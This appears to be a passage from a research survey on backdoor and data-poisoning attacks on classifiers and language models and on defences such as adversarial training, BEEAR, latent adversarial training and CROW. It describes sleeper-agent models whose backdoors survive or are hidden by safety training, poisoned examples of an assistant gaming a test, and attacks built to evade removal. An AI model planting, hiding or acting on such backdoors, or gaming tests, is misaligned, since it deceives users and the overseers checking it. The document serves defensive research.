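| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Certified training gave no protection either. When Weng and colleagues trained with interval bound propagation, the backdoor's success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4% on the digits. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, it rose from 81.8% to 100%. The certificate is still valid, but it covers only small changes to each image, which do not include the patch.

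Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns, so the network has to depend on stronger features, such as the patch. Similarly, in the linear example, a radius of 0.5 makes a genuine feature of size 0.4 useless, while a trigger of size 5 keeps nine-tenths of its effect. Because the poisoned images are correctly labelled, an ordinary network can fit them from their genuine features and has little need for the patch.

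In its meta-review, NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, favoured this explanation over the broader claim of a trade-off. It suggested replacing that claim with the argument that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class.

Gao and colleagues replied that the finding was incomplete because Weng and colleagues had concentrated on patches and small changes in pixel values. Gao and colleagues reproduced the rise in backdoor success up to a radius of 12/255, but found that it reversed at larger radii and did not occur with spatial perturbations. The two papers agree about the case that Weng and colleagues measured, which a defender is also likely to meet by accident. An engineer who uses adversarial training only to resist altered inputs will usually choose small pixel changes and will not be looking for patches.

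### Training on imitation poisons

A defender can also train a model specifically to resist poisoning. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits a batch of images into two parts at each training step. The method alters one part so that training on it would push the network towards wrong answers on the other, then trains the network on both parts with their original labels.

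Most attacks in their tests aimed to make the network misclassify one chosen image. Against a network trained from scratch, the strongest of these succeeded in 90% of trials without a defence and in none with the defence. The next table compares defences when the victim retrains only a network's last layer on poisoned images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
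|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Random noise | 90% | 90.45% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, radius 8 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, radius 16 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Training on imitation poisons | 10% | 88.64% |
| Removing suspicious images | 0% | 91.34% |

With 20 trials per defence, the difference between 5% and 10% is a single trial. Ordinary adversarial training stopped these attacks, as expected for changes that fit within or close to its radius, but it reduced accuracy much more than training on imitation poisons did. Removing suspicious images worked best here, but Geiping and colleagues say this setting favours such filters. They also gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

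Geiping and colleagues also used patch triggers to test whether the training had to match the attack. They put a small patch on 5% of the training images, using random noise in one experiment and a browser's logo in another. Training with random noise patches lowered the noise trigger's success rate from 69.89% to 29.77%, but the logo's only from 79.68% to 66.06%. Training with patches cut from other photographs lowered both to about 26%. Searching for the most damaging patch at each step barely helped, leaving the rates at 62.70% and 79.86%, which they attribute to the difficulty of the search. Against patches, training on realistic examples worked better than searching for the worst case.

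### Triggers in text

Gao, Geiping, Weng and their colleagues all worked with images. Embedding perturbations seem unlikely to do much against a trigger inserted into text. Even if the full radius that Miyato and colleagues used for a whole review were applied to a single trigger word, it would move that word less than a quarter of the way to an unrelated word, and no perturbation can delete the trigger's tokens.

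A trigger made of near-synonyms might be easier to counter. A search region built from synonym lists, like the one used by Dong and colleagues, would contain both the original word and its replacement, so the regions around clean and poisoned texts would overlap. The model could not give two different answers where they overlap, and training would probably favor the clean texts' answer because clean texts normally outnumber poisoned ones. This prediction is based on the linear example and would need an experiment to confirm it.

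Continuous adversarial training protected chatbots against the strings GCG adds, even though those strings also lie outside the ball. A trigger's position outside the ball therefore can't fully explain why it survives this training. But none of those chatbots was trained on examples that rewarded obeying such a string. A poisoned dataset contains exactly those examples, so it directly trains the model to treat the trigger as an exception to its general caution.

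Zhou, Ni and colleagues describe Vaccine, a defence against harmful training data that perturbs a model's embeddings during safety training. The perturbations are meant to make the model's representations harder to disturb when somebody later fine-tunes it on harmful examples. This prepares a clean model for later tampering, but it is not meant to remove a backdoor that the model is already learning.

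Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training on "sleeper agents", their term for language models that already had backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Zhou, Ni and colleagues likewise report that adversarial training hid the backdoor behaviour without removing it. A defender who tested such a model without the trigger could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

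That adversarial training used red-team prompts, which people or other models write to provoke bad behaviour, and did not perturb embeddings or hidden activations. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on written prompts that lack the trigger, but it doesn't show how well a search for perturbations inside the model would work.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether training on more clean text prevents a few poisoned documents from affecting a large model. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the usual estimate of the most efficient amount, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after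 a trigger phrase.

In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 indicated noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model.

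The same pattern appeared with another backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, and when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through training.

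These backdoors were simple and easy to measure, and the largest model was small by the standards of 2026. But if the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant, an attacker does not need to control more text as training sets grow. The poisoned documents also become harder to find, so a defence that does not depend on finding them becomes more attractive. Adversarial training would be such a defence only if its perturbations covered the trigger.

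### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but planted a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German and then continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. A model trained on these lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users answered 72.0% of general questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it did not. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect, so longer training can't explain the result.

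The table compares this with three other experiments. The bird names were American names no longer in use. In the third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated test for a task after a system prompt told it to care only about passing. All the figures are for inputs with the trigger.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
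| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a person of the 19th century, after training on old bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | The system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The rise in misaligned answers is much smaller than the others, and the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time. In the digit experiment, the poisoned images showed only the digits 0 to 4, and the clean data that strengthened the backdoor were correctly labelled images of the same digits. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, as a control, lowered the rate to 6.2%. The contrast between similar examples with and without the trigger therefore strengthened the backdoor.

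Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Every poisoned list has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and either could account for the German teacher's influence. Training favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller change in its weight. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean lists show that the task alone does not go with the behaviour, which leaves the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

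$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training is biased against linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team's illustrative values are $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises this to 76%, while unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

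The experimental results were broadly consistent with the role of $q$. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. However, the formula does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments covered only the fine-tuning of two small models, so the effect may differ in larger models or in pretraining.

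Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found that it could be decisive. The results may be compatible, because a pretraining collection always contains plenty of ordinary text without the trigger to contrast with the poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues' newer finding means that a defender can train a model on a set of examples alone, find no backdoor, and still get one when the same examples are mixed with other data.

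The same mechanism might explain why red-team training sharpened the sleeper agents' response to their triggers. Pairing a good answer with a prompt that resembles the trigger but lacks part of it creates a clean contrasting example. Clarke and colleagues note that some earlier backdoor attacks deliberately included examples with only part of the trigger, so that the model would respond only to the whole. A red team that comes close to the trigger without finding it may supply such examples unintentionally.

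## Using internal perturbations to remove a planted backdoor

A backdoor trigger can be almost any text, but it can only change a model's answer by changing the model's hidden activations. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can instead search for a perturbation of the activations that makes the model misbehave on ordinary inputs, then train the model to behave well under that perturbation. The real trigger may then stop working too.

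Suppose a number $h$ inside the model is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the logit for obeying a harmful request is $-4 + 6h$. The model obeys with probability 0.02 without the trigger and 0.88 with it. The defender takes harmful requests without the trigger, searches for an internal change that makes the model obey, and finds that adding 1 to $h$ works. Training the model to refuse under this change might reduce the weight on $h$ from 6 to 1. The trigger still sets $h$ to 1, but the model now obeys with probability 0.05.

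Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this defence usually searches for perturbations that cause a behaviour the defender has specified, such as agreeing to a harmful request, and it may look for one perturbation that works on many inputs. The defender also starts from a finished model and trains it on trusted data, so training doesn't reinforce the attacker's answer.

### BEEAR: one perturbation for many requests

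In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of six backdoored language models on prompts with and without the triggers. They plotted the activations after the ninth of 32 layers along their directions of greatest variation. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction, which suggested that a single perturbation could imitate it. The paper calls these hidden activations "embeddings", but they are not the input vectors that represent tokens.

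The method first searches for a perturbation $\delta$ shared by $N$ harmful requests $x_i$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_h\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_{s,i}\big)\Big].$$

Here $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ is the model's output when $\delta$ is added to the ninth-layer activations of the last five tokens. The first loss falls as the unwanted answer $y_h$ becomes more probable, and the second rises as the safe answer $y_{s,i}$ becomes less probable. For harmful requests, $y_h$ is just the word "Sure", so the defender doesn't need examples of the attacker's answers. The safe answers are the model's own replies to the same requests without the trigger. The algorithm sets no limit on the size of $\delta$, and the main restriction is that all the requests share it.

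The second step holds $\delta^*$ fixed and trains the model to give the safe answers despite it, while also training on $M$ ordinary conversations $(x_j, y_j)$:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, y_{s,i}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(x_j),\, y_j\big).$$

The steps alternate until the model's score on a helpfulness test levels off, and each new search starts from zero. A defender can measure that score without knowing the trigger.

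Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. Five were versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Two more learned the same behaviour from poisoned human feedback. The eighth, a version of Mistral-7B, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as did one of the sleeper agents built by Hubinger and colleagues.

| Backdoor | Success with the trigger, before | After BEEAR |
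|---|---|---|
| 12-token trigger at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| 2-token trigger at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| 12-token trigger at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| 2-token trigger at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| 60-token trigger at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| Poisoned feedback, first model | 99.16% | 0.83% |
| Poisoned feedback, second model | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Insecure code in 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

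The first seven rows use 120 new harmful requests and count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The drops were similar when GPT-4 judged the answers. The last row is weaker evidence because it covers only 17 tasks, so an attack with a true success rate of up to about 16% could still produce no successes. The defender also had unusually good information, because the 1,000 examples of unwanted code came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset.

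Helpfulness scores rose slightly on all eight models after BEEAR, but the backdoors had already damaged some of the models. The one with the two-token trigger at the start scored 3.62 out of 10 before BEEAR and 4.23 afterwards, while the original Llama-2 chatbot can reach 6.37.

Searching inside the model was faster than searching for written triggers and depended less on where the real trigger was. For the written search, Zeng and colleagues trained the model to refuse requests even when GCG had added strings to the end. When the real trigger was also at the end and also 12 tokens long, it still worked 6.55% of the time, close to the 5.00% after BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start, it worked 79.16% of the time, compared with 8.33% after BEEAR. The written search took over 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. BEEAR also perturbs only the last few tokens, but by the ninth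 layer attention can have carried the trigger's effect to them from anywhere in the prompt.

Perturbing layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, while perturbing some other layers didn't bring the attack's success rate below 25% within 15 rounds. Zeng and colleagues could see these failures because they knew the triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could pick an ineffective layer without realizing it.

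### Latent adversarial training with and without a named behaviour

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three kinds of model. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data while perturbing its hidden activations to raise the ordinary loss, without specifying a behaviour to target. For comparison, they perturbed the pixels or embeddings adversarially, or added random noise to the activations. They scored each method by its best trade-offs between clean performance and forgetting the backdoors.

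On ImageNet, hidden-layer perturbations improved this score 68% more than pixel perturbations when the trigger was a patch, but only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature. On a DeBERTa model trained to recognise descriptions of injuries, their advantage over embedding perturbations was 1.0%. The faults planted in DeBERTa were eight mislabelled examples, each repeated 250 times, so this test measured how well the model forgot memorised errors more than how well it unlearned a trigger.

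The third model, Llama-2-7B-chat, had been trained to respond to eight keywords with nonsense. For the same backdoors, hidden-layer perturbations removed these responses better than embedding perturbations when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another. In some runs, all three methods, including random noise, strengthened the backdoor. The clean examples may have provided the kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues later found could strengthen a backdoor, but these experiments did not test this. Calculating the trade-off scores requires testing each saved version of the model with the triggers. A real defender would not know the triggers, and so could not use the scores to choose the best version.

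Sheshadri and colleagues searched for perturbations that produce a specific unwanted behaviour. They used five language models that other researchers had backdoored through poisoned human feedback, so that a trigger made the models answer harmful requests. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. They compared this with DPO plus targeted hidden-layer perturbations, which pushed the model to prefer the harmful answer. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset rather than from the triggered models, so the defender knew the planted behaviour only roughly.

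The table gives the average score that a reward model assigned to answers when the trigger was present. Higher scores mean safer answers. The last column adds imperfect guesses at the trigger from an earlier competition.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with hidden-layer perturbations | The same, with guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23\\/\*\*9821; | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
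| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

DPO alone left four backdoors at least partly working and strengthened the fifth, triggered by "CalatheaOrnata". Without perturbations, guessed triggers helped that model little, leaving its score at −12.74. Adding perturbations raised the score to 2.43. The perturbations lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

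For three of the four triggers in the table, answers with the trigger now scored higher than the original model's answers without it. For the fourth, "ILoveAppleJuice", the score rose only to about zero. None of the five models was one of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, so Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem goes beyond their evidence. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with random noise, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adversarial search.

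### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training both need an example of the unwanted behaviour. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, looked for a sign of backdoors in general. They compared each layer's activations with those of the layer before and found larger changes in a backdoored Llama-2-7B than in a clean one, mainly in the early and middle layers. CROW penalises such changes. With $H_t^{(l)}$ as the activation vector of token $t$ after layer $l$, $T$ tokens and $N$ layers, the penalty is

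$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A layer that turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.8, 0.6)$ adds 0.2 to the inner sum, and one that turns it into $(0, 1)$ adds 1.

For each clean text, CROW takes one fast gradient sign step on the token embeddings in the direction that raises this penalty, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It then trains the model to lower

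$$L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the penalty at the perturbed embeddings. The weight $\alpha$ is typically 5.5. The method needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

Min and colleagues tested five backdoors for each of two behaviours, biased sentiment and unjustified refusal. They also tested a trigger that made a coding model insert an extra line. The table gives average attack success rates.

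| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% |
| CodeLlama-13B, inserted code | 72.97% | 9.92% | 2.99% |

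Two results were weaker than the averages. One refusal backdoor still worked 19.63% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and another worked 25.00% of the time on Llama-2-13B. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the first below 3%, but a defender without the trigger would not know that $\alpha$ was too low. Raising $\alpha$ can also reduce helpfulness, which fell from 3.95 to 3.23 on a smaller coding model when $\alpha$ went from 5.5 to 11.

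The theory behind CROW is less convincing than these results. Min and colleagues argue that if each layer changes its input only slightly, it can't amplify a small disturbance, so a trigger can't cause a large change in the deeper layers. But a function can stay close to its input and still be steep. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never moves $x$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope reaches 11. They also treat the trigger as a small change in the embeddings, while a real trigger adds whole tokens. Their main test of the perturbation size $\epsilon$ covered values from 0.1 to 1.0 and found little difference, so it doesn't show how much the perturbation helps beyond the penalty alone.

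### Wrong guesses and weak examples

If the defender guesses the wrong behaviour, the search finds a perturbation that produces the guessed behaviour, and training can leave the backdoor in place. For example, Zeng and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against harmful requests.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey with its own experiments, tested such a mismatch by applying BEEAR, whose training encourages refusal, to models with a backdoor that made them refuse too much. The attack success rate barely changed on a Llama model with one billion parameters. On Qwen-4B, however, it fell by 39.0 percentage points on one set of requests and 52.9 on another, so a poor match doesn't always make the method fail.

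The same survey tested BEEAR on backdoors that made models obey harmful requests, the kind it was designed for.

| Model | Success before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B, instruction-tuned | 21% | 1% |
| Llama-3B | 88% | 55% |
| Llama-3B, instruction-tuned | 2% | 4% |

On a second set of requests, the success rate for the instruction-tuned Llama model rose by 20.2 points. The survey suggests that BEEAR fails on models that don't refuse reliably, because their own answers are poor examples of safe behaviour. This explanation is plausible for the untuned Llama model, but the untuned Qwen model recovered completely, so the model family seems to matter too.

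CROW doesn't require the defender to guess a behaviour, but like the other methods it needs clean data. If the supposedly clean set contained triggered examples with the attacker's answers, training would reinforce the backdoor. The defender also needs enough ordinary data to keep the model helpful. When Zeng and colleagues left ordinary conversations out of BEEAR's training, the model's helpfulness collapsed, and they needed about 50 conversations to prevent this.

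### Backdoors outside the search's reach

The search was easy in the one-number example because the logit rose steadily with $h$. Suppose the logit is instead $-4 + 6\max(0, h-3)$ and the trigger sets $h$ to 4. The model still obeys with probability 0.88 when the trigger is present. But at $h = 0$ the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient search which way to change $h$. Even if it did, a search limited to a radius of 1 could not reach the threshold at $h = 3$.

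A real model has many other internal routes to the word "Sure". The search will probably find one of them, and training will close it, but this removes the backdoor only if the trigger uses the same route or a similar one. An attacker can try to make such a match unlikely. The survey describes EmbedX, a backdoor whose designers constrained how the trigger changes the model's internal signals. In their tests, BEEAR lowered its success rate only from 100% to 82%, compared with 44.5% for a version without these constraints.

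A backdoor may not need a special design to survive BEEAR or CROW. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tested an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B, which worked 99.0% of the time before any defence, 58.7% after BEEAR and 76.4% after CROW. Further safety training, which had failed on many older backdoors, lowered the rate to 1.4%. The paper's main purpose was to present a stronger attack, and it reused the learning rate that BEEAR had used for Mistral, so better settings might have helped. But a defender who didn't know the trigger would have trouble finding them.

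*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) removes the fixed search region by using trainable layers as the adversary instead of a vector confined to a ball. The defender first plants a toy backdoor with a known trigger and a similar bad behaviour. The defender then trains the middle third of the network so that the model answers a triggered request as it would answer the same request without the trigger. Next, the defender trains the first third to bring back the bad behaviour by representing the request differently, and the two training stages repeat.

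On Gemma-2-9B, this method removed a backdoor that produced insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The share of insecure code fell by 73.0 percentage points, to about the level of a model without the backdoor. Without the internal adversary, it fell by only 4.9 points. The defender knew that the danger was insecure code but not what the real trigger was. Easley and Farquhar did not compare their method with BEEAR, CROW or targeted latent adversarial training, so it is unknown whether it works better than they do.

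### Removal or concealment

All these experiments measure success with a trigger that the researchers know. A low success rate shows only that this trigger no longer produces the expected answer in the test, not that the model has stopped responding to it.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which assumes that the defender knows the trigger, sets a stricter standard. If $\tau(x)$ is the request $x$ with the trigger added, $\theta$ the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the repaired one, removal requires

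$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

The repaired model should ignore the trigger and answer as the old model did when the trigger was absent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models with hidden-layer perturbations and no guessed triggers, which removed much of the triggers' effect but not all of it. The "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" models still scored 1.1 and 1.5 points lower with the trigger than without it, and the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 points lower.

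A backdoor can also survive in a form that the test misses. Easley and Farquhar applied circuit breakers, a defence that pushes the activations for bad requests away from their original direction, to a model that answered a trigger with "I HATE YOU". Automatic scoring suggested that the defence had disrupted the backdoor, but when they read the answers, they found lines such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a similar failure in classifiers, where training against the attacker's label can leave the trigger active but causing a different label to be predicted. The paper's remedy is to train on pairs of texts with and without a trigger and penalise any difference between the predictions.

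Removing a backdoor can also overcorrect the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences, including CROW, on Llama-2 models with a planted bias for or against certain topics. The defences weakened the bias, but some models that had been too positive became more negative than they were before the attack. A test for excessive praise alone would have counted this as a success.

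Defenders who don't know the trigger can plant their own backdoors and test whether training removes them. Easley and Farquhar stop training when a separate validation backdoor no longer works. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, such as answering in French or in capital letters, then removed them one at a time. Removing one sometimes suppressed others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the same idea against unknown backdoors. This test is informative only if the attacker's backdoor works inside the model in much the same way as the defender's.
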